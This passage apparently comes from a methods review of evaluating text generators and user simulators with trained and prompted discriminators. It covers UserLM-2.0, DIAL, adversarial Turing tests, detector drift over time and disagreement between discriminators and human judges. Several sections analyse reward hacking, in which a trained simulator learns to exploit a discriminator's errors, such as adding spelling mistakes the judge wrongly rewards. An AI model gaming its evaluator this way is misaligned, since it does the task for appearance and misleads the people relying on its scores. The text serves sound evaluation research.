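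The two pooled scores are comparable, but the two specific scores aren't strictly comparable. Both scores fell for tasks of every size, from one sub-goal to seven. Pangram's increase came from the larger tasks. Its score rose from 20 to 45 on tasks with seven sub-goals and fell from 91 to 89 on tasks with one.

One possible explanation is that the starting model sometimes began writing the assistant's part, which a detector of assistants' writing such as Pangram is well suited to catch. Reinforcement learning would have penalized this. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

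The pass rate is most misleading for the run without coverage or ending rewards. That run has the highest pass rate of any simulator, 81.2%, but its conversations averaged only 2.7 with the specific discriminator. Because scores can't be negative, that average means at most 5.4% of the conversations scored 50 or more. By the same reasoning, at most 30.6% passed with the pooled discriminator. Subtracting both from 81.2% shows that at least 45% of the conversations passed only with Pangram.

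By the same arithmetic, if a conversation had to pass all three judges, UserLM-2.0 could succeed at most 18.8% of the time, twice its specific score of 9.4, and the starting point at most 50.6%. The true figures could be much lower for both. This rule might also reject many real users, since their average of 84.3 from the pooled discriminator allows up to 31% of them to fall below 50. Combining the judges in either way hides their disagreement, so it is better to report each one separately.

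UserLM-2.0 is still a considerably better tool for testing assistants than its starting point. The share of valid conversations rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, mainly because the simulator stayed on task. Coverage rose from 76.0% to 88.0%, and the share of conversations that ended properly rose from 62.5% to 82.8%. The simulator also became more like real users in how often its messages added nothing to the task. The share of such messages fell from 18.6% to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% for real users. But it used 59 words for each sub-goal, up from 54, while real users used 34.

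Human judgments could help settle whether the final model sounds more or less natural than the starting model, but neither the main text nor the appendices report any human ratings of it. Gul and colleagues did read some of the conversations and label examples by hand for the prompted judges' instructions.

### Making the discriminator harder to fool

An earlier project used a generator to improve the discriminator, rather than the reverse. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted an evaluator of chatbot replies that would not give high scores to nonsense. They alternated between attack and defence. In each attack, they trained a generator on the discriminator's score until the discriminator's accuracy fell below a set level or the generator reached a step limit. In each defence, they trained the discriminator on the replies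 that had just fooled it.

This method differed from the usual adversarial training in two ways. The discriminator trained on the replies from all previous rounds, because one trained only on the latest attack stopped detecting earlier ones. The generator restarted from its original state before every attack, because early attackers often succeeded with ungrammatical text, such as mock-biblical nonsense in answer to "Why does anything exist?", and this was hard to correct with later training.

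A second classifier, which checked whether a reply fitted the conversation, contributed to the score. Without it, attackers tended to find one pattern that worked everywhere, and the discriminator learned little from seeing it repeatedly. After about 30 rounds, the full version's accuracy stayed above 75% on all past attacks.

The table compares it with an ordinary discriminator and with one trained in the usual adversarial way. GPT-3 and the copying system were not used in the training.

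| Source of the machine replies | Ordinary training | Usual adversarial training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a line from the conversation | 97.7% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| DialoGPT, likeliest words | 80.7% | 54.4% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampled words | 45.8% | 48.2% | 69.5% |
| Strongest trained attacker | 51.8% | 41.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, likeliest words | 69.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampled words | 46.0% | 58.9% | 62.6% |

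The full method gave the highest accuracy on everything except the copied lines, where the ordinary discriminator was one point better. The usual adversarial training was often worse than ordinary training, so training against an adversary doesn't guarantee a robust discriminator. Text made by sampling words was harder to detect than text made by choosing the likeliest ones, as in 2017. For sampled GPT-3 replies, accuracy reached only 62.6%. Gao and colleagues did not have people judge the replies, so it isn't clear how much of the low accuracy was due to good replies and how much to a weak discriminator.

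Retraining the discriminator as the generator changes has limits too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the generator and the evaluator may settle into a new and less obvious form of reward hacking. A retrained discriminator also detects only the differences that its design and inputs allow. If its input leaves out the assistant's messages, for instance, it can't detect whether the simulated user is responding sensibly to them.

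Another approach limits how much the generator can gain from the judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* used a prompted language model with 397 billion parameters as the judge. It compared each simulated message with the one a real user had sent and gave a score from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the simulated message looked much more like the real user's than the actual message did. The reward stopped rising at a score of 5, because early experiments had produced messages that the judge scored as far more human than the real ones. A separate penalty applied to messages whose length differed too much from the real message's.

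Human participants were also fooled more often after the reinforcement learning. When shown both messages, they chose the simulated one as the real user's 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit comments, up from 49% and 41%. A prompted judge can therefore be a useful reward, contrary to what the UserLM-2.0 experiments might suggest. The judge in this study was more than 40 times the size of the one Gul and colleagues used for their prompted rewards, and it judged single messages with access to the person's earlier writing. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the judge's size, the cap or the length penalty explains the different results.

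### Separate judges for training and reporting

Once a generator has been trained on a discriminator's scores, a high score from that discriminator is poor evidence of quality. Testing on new texts doesn't solve this. In the invented example, the chatbot would fool the original discriminator 100% of the time, no matter how many new messages were tested.

The evaluator needs at least a new discriminator trained on the finished generator's output. Both discriminators that Gul and colleagues trained for their evaluation meet this condition, but they are built on the same language model as the reward discriminator, so they could share some of its blind spots. Pangram is the only one of the three judges with a different design and different training data, yet it was the most lenient towards UserLM-2.0.

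A judge from another developer can also share some of the training judge's weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks their models had learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which they had not used in training, but did not say that the tricks failed. Language models may reward similar features in a reply, such as thoroughness and politeness, and a generator that exploits this in one judge will then score well with another.

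The checkpoint also has to be chosen independently of the reporting judge. Gul and colleagues set a minimum for coverage, then chose the checkpoint whose message lengths and numbers of turns were closest to those of real conversations. None of the three reporting judges influenced that choice. An evaluator can use the same judge for the reward and for choosing a checkpoint, as long as a different judge scores the final version.

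## How scores drift as generators, discriminators and human writing change

Developers often want to know whether this year's generator is better than last year's, but a score can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. Suppose a chatbot's fooling rate rises from 30% to 55% between two releases. The new version may write more like people, or it may have replaced its old patterns with new ones that were absent from the discriminator's training data. If the team retrained the discriminator between the releases, the two scores come from different discriminators. If human writing has changed, the reference texts may no longer represent the writing the chatbot should resemble.

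### Two generators and two discriminators

Suppose a team has saved its chatbots from 2024 and 2025 and trained one discriminator on each, with the same design and number of texts. It set each discriminator's threshold so that it correctly labels 90% of that year's human texts. The table gives invented fooling rates on 500 texts from each chatbot.

| | 2024 discriminator | 2025 discriminator |
|---|---|---|
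| 2024 chatbot | 30% | 45% |
| 2025 chatbot | 55% | 25% |

If the team had kept only the 2024 discriminator, it would report that the pass rate rose from 30% to 55%. That comparison is valid because both chatbots were tested with the same discriminator, but the conclusion applies only to that discriminator. The 2025 discriminator passes only 25% of the same 2025 texts, which still contain clear signs of machine writing that the 2024 discriminator never learned to detect.

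The 2025 discriminator reverses the ranking, passing the old chatbot 45% of the time and the new one 25%. This doesn't prove that the new chatbot is worse, because each discriminator is better at detecting the chatbot that supplied its training texts.

A team that retrained its discriminator every year and published only the latest result would report 30% and then 25%. Because the two discriminators here had the same design and amount of training data, these figures are a useful measure of how easily a discriminator built for the purpose can detect each chatbot. If the design or amount of data had differed, readers could learn little about the chatbots from the figures. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could be chance, and the two chatbots seem about equally detectable.

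Scoring the same texts with both discriminators shows how out of date the older one is. Their scores for the 2025 chatbot differ by 30 points, and none of that difference can be due to the chatbot.

If the chatbot had really become more humanlike, the 2025 discriminator might have passed 50% of its texts, close to the 55% that the old discriminator passed. The team would then need to rule out the possibility that the new discriminator was weak, for example by planting flawed texts to see whether it catches them. A pooled discriminator, trained on equal numbers of texts from both chatbots, would favour neither.

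### Tournaments between saved versions

The table can grow by one row and one column with each release. In this invented continuation, the last row gives the share of texts written by people in 2026 that each discriminator labels human.

| | 2024 discriminator | 2025 discriminator | 2026 discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 chatbot | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 2025 chatbot | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| 2026 chatbot | 20% | 60% | 26% |
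| People in 2026 | 81% | 86% | 90% |

Chatbots made no progress in three years against discriminators trained to detect them, with fooling rates of 30%, 25% and then 26%. Someone using only the 2025 discriminator would see a large improvement, because the 2026 chatbot fools it 60% of the time and its predecessor only 25%. But the 2024 discriminator detects 80% of the 2026 chatbot's texts, so the chatbot has probably gone back to a habit from 2024. Human writing seems to have changed too, since the 2024 discriminator accepted 90% of human texts in 2024 and now accepts 81% (last row).

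Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) introduced grids of this kind in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, where they called them tournaments and applied them to images. They saved 20 versions each of a generator and its discriminator during one training run on photographs of house numbers, then had every discriminator judge every generator. In each match, the discriminator saw a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. Every mistake, including labelling a real image fake, counted as a win for the generator, so a win rate of 0.5 meant the discriminator was guessing. A generator's tournament win rate was its average win rate across all discriminators.

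An average like this depends on which discriminators it includes. In the invented grid, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 chatbots have average fooling rates of 41.7%, 40% and 35.3%. Without the 2024 discriminator, the averages are 47.5%, 32.5% and 43%, and the 2026 chatbot moves from last place to second.

Olsson and colleagues therefore also used a skill rating system like those used to rank chess players. It estimates a skill level for every generator and discriminator, and a generator's rating rises more when it beats a strong discriminator than when it beats a weak one. The system doesn't need a match between every pair. When the researchers left out matches between versions from distant stages of training, the average win rate stopped being informative, but the skill ratings still tracked the generator's improvement.

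The ratings also worked on 70,000 hand-drawn pictures of apples, for which measures developed on photographs are unreliable. One such measure stopped improving after 1,300 training steps, even though the generated drawings still looked better with further training and the skill rating kept improving.

A rating is meaningful only within its own tournament, so a rating from 2024 can't be compared with one from 2026 unless the same players took part. The discriminators also judged one image at a time, and Olsson and colleagues admit that a generator with little variety can do well under those conditions. The method also assumes that a discriminator can judge generators it did not train against. That held for their image generators, though they offer no theory of when it should. It can fail for text. One discriminator that Meshi and colleagues trained on a shopping simulator accepted nearly everything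 a different simulator wrote. A full grid of results makes such a failure visible even when a single rating hides it.

A tournament between generators and discriminators is more useful if it also includes real samples and human judges. Olsson and colleagues entered real images as if they came from a generator, which shows how a perfect generator would score in their tournament. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that people can also take the discriminator's role and receive a rating.

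### DIAL: a new discriminator for every round

*DIAL* routinely retrains its discriminator, so it is a good test of how to interpret scores when the discriminator changes. Its main experiment simulates users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The simulator started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions, and was then trained for three more rounds.

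In each round, the simulator plays the user in 2,000 sessions with a fixed set of 14 chatbots. A new discriminator learns to tell these sessions from real ones, and after every user message it estimates the probability p that the session is real. The reward for message t is the change it causes in the log odds:

r_t = log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − log(p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}))

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, its reward is about −1.25. The simulator then writes eight alternatives to each of the two lowest-reward messages, and the discriminator ranks them. Two messages become a training pair only if the preferred one has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to make the preferred messages more likely. The next round starts with the improved simulator and a discriminator trained only on that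 simulator's sessions.

The discriminator from the first round's simulator was right 76.5% of the time across all messages, and the one from the second round's simulator 74.0%. Each discriminator had only 400 test sessions, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.3% at the fifth turn but rose from 87.4% to 90.1% at the 25th. After a single message, both discriminators were barely better than guessing, at 52.8% and 53.8%. These simulators could therefore pass for people briefly but not over a long conversation.

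Each discriminator had to detect a different simulator, so the accuracies, like the 30%, 25% and 26% in the invented grid, show how detectable each simulator is to a discriminator made by the same recipe. *DIAL* doesn't report how the earlier discriminators score the later simulators, or the reverse, so we can't tell whether a later simulator returned to a habit that an earlier discriminator would have detected. This could happen because each discriminator trains only on the newest simulator. Gao and colleagues found that a discriminator trained only on the latest attack stopped detecting earlier ones.

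Fortunately, the paper has other measures, which did not serve as training rewards.

| | Before DIAL | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy at picking the real session | 67% | 64% | 56% | 55% |
| Correlation with real chatbot failure rates | 0.528 | 0.685 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Divergence from the real mix of failures (lower is better) | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.318 | 0.148 |
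| Share of two-word phrases that are distinct (real users: 0.861) | 0.728 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.841 |

To measure human accuracy, four annotators each compared 25 pairs of sessions per simulator, one real and one simulated, with two minutes for each pair. The fall from 67% to 55% has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is suggestive but not certain. Resampling the judgments reproduced the full ranking of the four simulators only 19.5% of the time, though the simulators from rounds 2 and 3 each stayed in the top two more than 80% of the time. The annotators saw the right answer after every pair, so their judging could also change as they learned.

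The correlations measure how well the simulator serves its purpose, which is to find a chatbot's faults before real users do. GPT-5 read real and simulated sessions with the 14 chatbots and marked failures such as repeated questions or cold replies to someone in distress. A good simulator should produce more failures with the chatbots that fail real users more often. The correlation rose from 0.528 to 0.818 and then fell to 0.781 in the third round, while the mix of failure types kept getting closer to the real one. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% interval around 0.818 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, and the one around 0.528 from about 0 to 0.83, so that drop is far too small to interpret. GPT-5 is also an imperfect judge, since a human annotator agreed with only 45.2% of the failures it marked.

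A practical test was less successful than the paper suggests. Slingshot had retrained three chatbots to reduce their failures, but the attempt backfired. The simulator from before the DIAL rounds predicted that all three would get worse, and the paper describes the simulated and real trends as consistent. But among real users, the third chatbot's failure rate fell from 1.54% to 1.42%, a change small enough to be chance.

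### Do separate rounds prevent reward hacking?

*DIAL* claims that its separate rounds "naturally" prevent reward hacking. It argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the same discriminator keeps scoring the simulator's new text, so training can exploit the discriminator's errors more and more. In DIAL, the discriminator scores one batch of alternatives, and the simulator then trains on a fixed set of pairs. The simulator's new outputs aren't scored until the next round, when a new discriminator is used.

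This limits how far the simulator can exploit an error but doesn't remove the error from the pairs. Suppose the discriminator wrongly treats spelling mistakes as strong evidence of a real user. The preferred messages will then contain more spelling mistakes than the rejected ones, and DPO will teach the simulator to make them. The filter on the training pairs doesn't help, because the same discriminator computes the rewards. The next discriminator can learn that the simulator now misspells too many words, but this benefit comes from retraining, and Gul and colleagues also got it with continuous reinforcement learning. Nothing corrects what the simulator learns in the final round.

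The paper is more cautious in its list of limitations than in its argument, and lists as an assumption that the rewards reflect realism "rather than exploitable artifacts". The experiments don't directly test whether separate rounds prevent reward hacking, which would require a comparison with continuous training or with a discriminator that stays the same for all three rounds. The best evidence against serious reward hacking is that the human judgments, the correlation with real failures and the variety of phrases all improved over the three rounds as a whole. In the reward hacking described earlier, independent measures got worse while the reward rose. The results therefore support the conclusion that DIAL's simulators improved, but not that separate rounds will always prevent reward hacking.

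### Judges and generators from different years

A prompted judge's scores can change even if nobody retrains it, because its developer may replace the underlying model. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 15 language models, each used as both generator and judge. They took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and had each model write 1,000 texts to matching instructions, mostly of 150 to 300 words. Each model then labelled all 16,000 texts as human or machine, using the same prompt. The study groups the models into three periods: 2023 and early 2024, 2024 and 2025, and 2026.

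| Generators | Early judges: accuracy | Middle judges: accuracy | 2026 judges: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

Accuracy depends much more on the age of the judge than on the age of the generator. For example, GPT-4o was 73.4% accurate on a mixture of its own texts and the human ones, while GPT-5.5 was 98.9% accurate on the same mixture. If a team upgraded its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, its simulator would appear to get much worse even though the output had not changed.

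The types of error also changed. The early judges labelled most things human. They passed more than 80% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the human ones. The middle group passed 40% to 48% of machine texts but wrongly flagged 36.5% of human ones. The 2026 judges had a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. (The human texts had been public for some time, so newer models may have seen them in training, which could make this figure too favourable.)

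Whether newer generators are harder to detect depends on the judge. With the 2026 judges, the fooling rate rose from 7.2% for the oldest generators to 13.4% for the newest. With the early judges, it fell slightly, from 84.1% to 81.9%. The 2026 judges were much better at telling human from machine text, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that generators have become somewhat more humanlike.

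A trained discriminator is more accurate on its own generator's texts than on those of other generators, but prompted judges showed no consistent advantage on their own texts. MiMo V2.5 Pro was 5.9 points more accurate on its own texts than on those of other models in the same group, while DeepSeek-V3 was 8.2 points less accurate on its own.

Trained discriminators go out of date. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained classifiers on single sentences from scientific abstracts and from language-model rewrites of those abstracts. A classifier nearly always caught at least 89% of the sentences from the model it had trained on, but one trained on sentences by Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b. In a comparison of the two models using that classifier, gpt-oss-120b would have seemed much more humanlike only because the classifier had not been trained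 on its writing.

Updates to commercial detectors can also change the scores of unchanged text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34.0% of its abstracts as written wholly or partly by AI, although it was almost perfect on older models. Pangram's version 3.3.2, released in May, did much better. An evaluator who scored the same GPT-5.4 abstracts in March and again in June would have seen the fooling rate fall sharply. In Pangram's own test, the detector had identified 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues can't fully explain why their 34.0% was so much lower, but they mention differences in text length and prompts as possible reasons.

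### When people's writing changes

People's vocabulary, punctuation and topics change even without AI, so comparing a user simulator with old human messages can favor outdated writing. Suppose 5% of people's messages contained a certain abbreviation in 2019 and 20% do in 2026. Two simulators differ only in how often they use it, with one including it in 5% of its messages and the other in 20%. Against references from 2019, the first simulator has a total variation distance of 0 and the second has a distance of 0.15. Against references from 2026, the two distances are swapped.

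This kind of drift is hard to measure because nobody can be sure that recent texts are free of machine writing. Ren and colleagues got around this by pretending that language models came into wide use after 2010. They trained classifiers on human abstracts from 2010 or earlier and tested them on abstracts from up to 2020, almost none of which a machine could have written.

A fixed classifier mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as machine-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. Many studies have relied on a method that Liang and colleagues published in 2024, which uses word frequencies to estimate what share of a collection is machine-written. When trained on text from 2010, it estimated that 2.3% of the sentences in 2010 abstracts were machine-written and 15.1% of those in 2020 abstracts. The true share was close to zero in both years, so the rise came from changes in how scientists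 write.

Scientific abstracts may change at a different rate from ordinary conversation, since new research topics bring new vocabulary. The figures are for individual sentences and would probably be better for longer texts, but they still show that a discriminator can lose much of its accuracy on human writing in ten years with no AI involved.

Ren and colleagues propose countering drift with test-time adaptation, which means retraining a classifier on the unlabelled texts it has to judge. To handle changes in human writing, their method starts with texts known to be machine-written and a recent batch of unknown origin. It alternates between estimating how much of the batch is machine-written and training the classifier to separate the known machine texts from the rest of the batch. The classifier can then learn what current human writing looks like without anyone labelling it. The method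 correctly labelled 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. A version that also used labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%.

The version of the method with the steadiest results on human text was worse at detecting machine text. Adaptation works only if human and machine texts still differ and the new texts in the batch have enough in common for the classifier to find a pattern. Because the classifier changes slightly with every batch, an evaluator who uses it to track a generator over the years has to save every version.

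People evaluating a generator have an easier problem than companies that detect AI text for the public. They know which texts their generator wrote and can always produce more, so they can retrain the discriminator on labelled examples. The only hard part is getting recent human text. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write and checking that they don't use AI, and they add that paid writing differs from other human writing.

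### More flags can mean three different things

A common way to look for machine text among recent references is to run a detector over them and count the flags. The share of flagged texts depends on the detector's false-alarm rate and on two other quantities. Prevalence is the share of texts that really are machine-written, and sensitivity is the share of machine texts that the detector flags:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

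Suppose 20% of the messages on a forum are machine-written, and a detector has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, or 11.6% of the messages. A year later it flags 19.6%. The table gives three explanations that each produce exactly that figure.

| What changed | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |
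| More machine-written messages | 36.7% | 50% | 2% | 19.6% |
| A better detector, or more detectable machine text | 20% | 90% | 2% | 19.6% |
| Human writing that has moved away from the detector's training data | 20% | 50% | 12% | 19.6% |

The flagged share alone can't distinguish these explanations. To do so, the evaluator needs controls from the second year. Texts from the language models now in use give the current sensitivity, and new texts known to be human give the current false-alarm rate. The equation then yields the prevalence:

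prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a measured sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the result is 0.176 / 0.88, or 20%. With last year's sensitivity, the evaluator would have got 36.7% and either discarded far too many references or concluded that the forum was being overrun by generated text.

Estimates of how much text is machine-written already depend on the method used. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on 2020 data and applied them to later abstracts. The ordinary classifiers estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive classifier did. The true increase is unknown, but the smaller estimate is more plausible because the adaptive method was more accurate in the 2010 to 2020 test and its estimate is close to that of Pangram 3.3.2.

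### Monitoring a score over time

Evaluators need a fixed point of comparison to follow a generator over several years. They can use an anchor set, which is an unchanging collection of texts of known origin and date. It might hold 500 human texts from 2026, 500 texts from each saved generator, and some deliberately damaged texts. These texts must be kept out of the training data of any later discriminator, which could otherwise memorise them.

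Each time the evaluator scores new output, they also score the anchors with the same judge. A saved discriminator running on the evaluator's own computers should give the anchors the same scores as before, apart from tiny numerical differences. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the software that cleans up spaces and line breaks. A shift in an online detector's anchor scores can reveal an update that its provider never announced.

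An evaluator can't detect changes in human writing from the anchors, because the anchors stay the same. To detect them, the evaluator has to collect new human texts at regular intervals, from the same kind of writers and for the same tasks as the original references. If the saved discriminator accepts the anchors as often as before but the new texts less often, either human writing has changed or the new sample comes from a different kind of writer.

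Evaluators should also record which version of the judge produced each score. For a trained discriminator, this means saving the model, its training data, its threshold and its text preprocessing steps. For a prompted judge, it means recording the exact model, prompt and settings. When a new judge replaces an old one, both should score the same current texts and the same saved outputs of earlier generators. The evaluator can then recalculate the whole history with the new judge, so that a change of judge isn't mistaken for a change in the generator.

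That is possible only while the old judge is still available. Yuan and colleagues could include few early models in their grid because companies had withdrawn many of them. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this risk, and a new judge can at least score old generators if their texts were saved.

It helps to decide in advance which changes will trigger a review, such as a rise in false alarms on new human texts. Suppose a discriminator flagged 10% of 500 human texts at the start, and the evaluator tests another 500 every month. The standard error of the difference between the first sample and a later one is about 1.9 percentage points. A trigger at two standard errors would go off by chance fairly often over a year of monthly checks, so a trigger at three standard errors, or a rise to about 16%, is better.

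A new version of the generator is another reason to check the saved discriminator. The evaluator should train a new discriminator on that version's output and compare the two on the same unseen texts. If the new discriminator is much more accurate, the saved one is out of date, and a rise in the rate at which the generator fools it is not evidence of better writing.

An evaluator can correct for drift by setting a new threshold if all the discriminator's scores have shifted but it still ranks human texts above machine texts as well as before (an unchanged AUROC). If the ranking has got worse, no threshold will repair it, and the evaluator has to retrain the discriminator on current texts and score the saved generators again.

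## Where discriminators and human judges disagree

A discriminator can be up to date, pass every check and still rank generators differently from people. In 2017, Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a generator would do better with human judges if it fooled their discriminator more often. In 2019, a large experiment with product reviews suggested that such a generator might do worse.

### Twelve generators of product reviews

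In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) studied which automatic evaluators could stand in for people. They chose product reviews because most internet users know how a review should sound, and because a review makes sense without a preceding conversation. They trained 11 generators on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films, and added a twelfth, a Google language model trained mainly on news. A sensible judge should not rate that model above the ones trained on reviews.

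Four of the generators used adversarial training. Three others received information about the product, and another three were the same recurrent network at temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Gârbacea and colleagues trained seven pooled discriminators on a collection containing about 255,000 generated reviews. Three were neural networks, and four were simpler classifiers that counted words and short phrases.

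For the human judgments, they drew 150 reviews from each generator and added 1,800 real ones, for a total of 3,600. Each of 900 crowd workers labelled ten real and ten generated reviews, so every review received five votes. Individual votes were right 66.61% of the time and majority votes 72.63%. The workers tended to label reviews as real. Individually, they recognised 79% of the real reviews but only 54% of the generated ones. Taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 88% on real reviews but only to 57% on generated ones, because for many generated reviews most of the workers made the same mistake. Five of the seven discriminators were more accurate than the majority vote, though they were tested on a larger set of reviews.

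Each judge also ranked the generators, placing first the one whose reviews it caught least often. The table shows how often one neural discriminator, a recurrent network, caught each generator's reviews. Lexical diversity is the share of a generator's words and phrases that are distinct.

| Generator | Adversarial | Caught by the discriminator | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE SeqGAN | yes | 41% | 0.76 |
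| Recurrent network, temperature 1.0 | no | 48% | 0.65 |
| SeqGAN | yes | 50% | 0.73 |
| Scheduled Sampling | no | 50% | 0.77 |
| RankGAN | yes | 66% | 0.75 |
| Google's news model | no | 85% | 0.77 |
| LeakGAN | yes | 87% | 0.75 |
| Attention Attribute to Sequence | no | 90% | 0.29 |
| Recurrent network, temperature 0.7 | no | 93% | 0.29 |
| Gated Contexts to Sequences | no | 98% | 0.11 |
| Recurrent network, temperature 0.5 | no | 99% | 0.13 |
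| Contexts to Sequences | no | 100% | 0.003 |

Gated Contexts to Sequences fooled people most often, even though this discriminator caught its text 98% of the time. The adversarial generators did well with the discriminators, but people easily spotted their text.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Twelve generators make 66 pairs. Tau between the recurrent discriminator and the individual human votes was −0.55, with 15 pairs in the same order and 51 in opposite orders. All seven discriminators correlated negatively with human judgments, with tau from −0.45 to −0.64 for individual votes and from −0.55 to −0.73 for majority votes. Specific discriminators also had a negative correlation (−0.45), so pooling wasn't the cause. BLEU, the old word-overlap score, had a tau of 0.76 with the individual votes, with 58 of the 66 pairs in the same order.

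### Why the rankings were reversed

Gârbacea and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is variety. They measured how much each generator's reviews overlapped with one another, and in 62 of the 66 pairs of generators, the more repetitive one fooled people more often. By contrast, the recurrent discriminator caught the more repetitive generator more often in 55 pairs.

Variety also explains the discriminators' ranking better than adversarial training does. An ordinary recurrent network at a temperature of 1.0 did about as well as the adversarial generators, and lowering its temperature to 0.5 raised the share of its text that was caught from 48% to 99%. LeakGAN is an exception, since its output was varied but the recurrent discriminator caught 87% of it.

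Their next explanation is that the discriminators had seen far more reviews than the human judges. A worker read ten generated reviews without knowing which came from the same generator, while the discriminators had trained on more than 22,000 reviews from almost every generator. One of the reviews by Contexts to Sequences includes the sentence "i love the characters and the story line", which is normal in a review of a novel. Only someone who had read hundreds of this generator's reviews would know that it writes little else.

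The workers probably compared each review with real ones they remembered. In their comments, they said they looked for grammatical errors, wrong words, contradictions, vagueness and a lack of emotion. The adversarial generators made many such errors. RankGAN, for example, produced "i love the circular inch screen . i am sad how it works". A few workers also distrusted reviews that seemed too likely to be real.

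This may also be why BLEU scores agreed with people's judgments. Gârbacea and colleagues compared each generated review with the ten most similar real ones, and a stock phrase nearly always has a close match among real reviews. BLEU, like the workers, therefore seems to miss repetition across reviews, so a generator that wrote the same typical review every time could do well with both.

The third explanation is that the labels were wrong. Some of the "real" Amazon reviews may have come from bots, which would have misled the discriminators during training. To test this, Gârbacea and colleagues rescored the trained discriminators on the 3,600 reviews, this time counting the majority vote as the right answer. The discriminators' correlations with human judgments became positive but were still weaker than BLEU's.

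This is weak evidence for wrong labels, because the new scoring creates some agreement by itself. Suppose people call 30% of one generator's reviews fake and 70% of another's. A discriminator that labels everything fake would now score 30% and 70%, matching the people's rates, so its correlation with them would be perfect. The real discriminators labeled most, though not all, of the generated reviews fake, and it's unclear how much of the improvement came from this effect. Retraining the discriminators on human votes would have been a better test.

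All the generators in the experiment date from before 2018, and three of the 12 are the same network at different temperatures, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about today's generators. But the conflict between typical wording and variety also appeared in a much stronger language model.

### Removing odd words fools people and helps discriminators

A language model that samples from all possible words occasionally picks a very unlikely one, which can derail the sentence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compares this decoding method (way of choosing words) with two that remove unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, here 40. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 96%, so the number of words varies from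 step to step.

They used GPT-2 to generate 250,000 texts with each method and paired them with 250,000 human texts from the web. The human texts resembled GPT-2's training data, so a discriminator couldn't succeed just by recognising a different kind of website. For each method, they trained a BERT discriminator and a simpler classifier that only counted words. University students judged a sample of the same kinds of text. The table gives accuracies for passages of 192 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

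| Decoding method | BERT discriminator | Word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 likeliest words) | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus (96% of the probability) | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| All words | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the discriminator. The students judged only 50 generated passages per method, so their percentages are rough, and the gap between 77% and 71% could be chance. Hashimoto and colleagues had found the same disagreement between people and discriminators when they generated news headlines at a lower sampling temperature.

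Top-k text contains few strange words, so readers find little to object to, but it uses common words too often. At the start of a top-k text, the 500 most common tokens account for about 80% of the probability, while in human text it takes at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. People miss this pattern, but even a classifier that only counts words can find it.

Part of the discriminator's success with top-k sampling came from how the texts began. When GPT-2 started without a prompt, the first token was always one of the same 40, and a discriminator could classify texts of only two tokens with about 90% accuracy. Starting GPT-2 with one human-written word lowered this to about 65%. For the longest texts, the same change lowered accuracy by only six percentage points, so most of the difference between human and generated text came after the first word.

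Ippolito and colleagues then tested each discriminator on text from the other decoding methods. Each row shows what the discriminator was trained on, and each column what it was tested on.

| Trained on | Top-k | Nucleus | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| All words | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mixture | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

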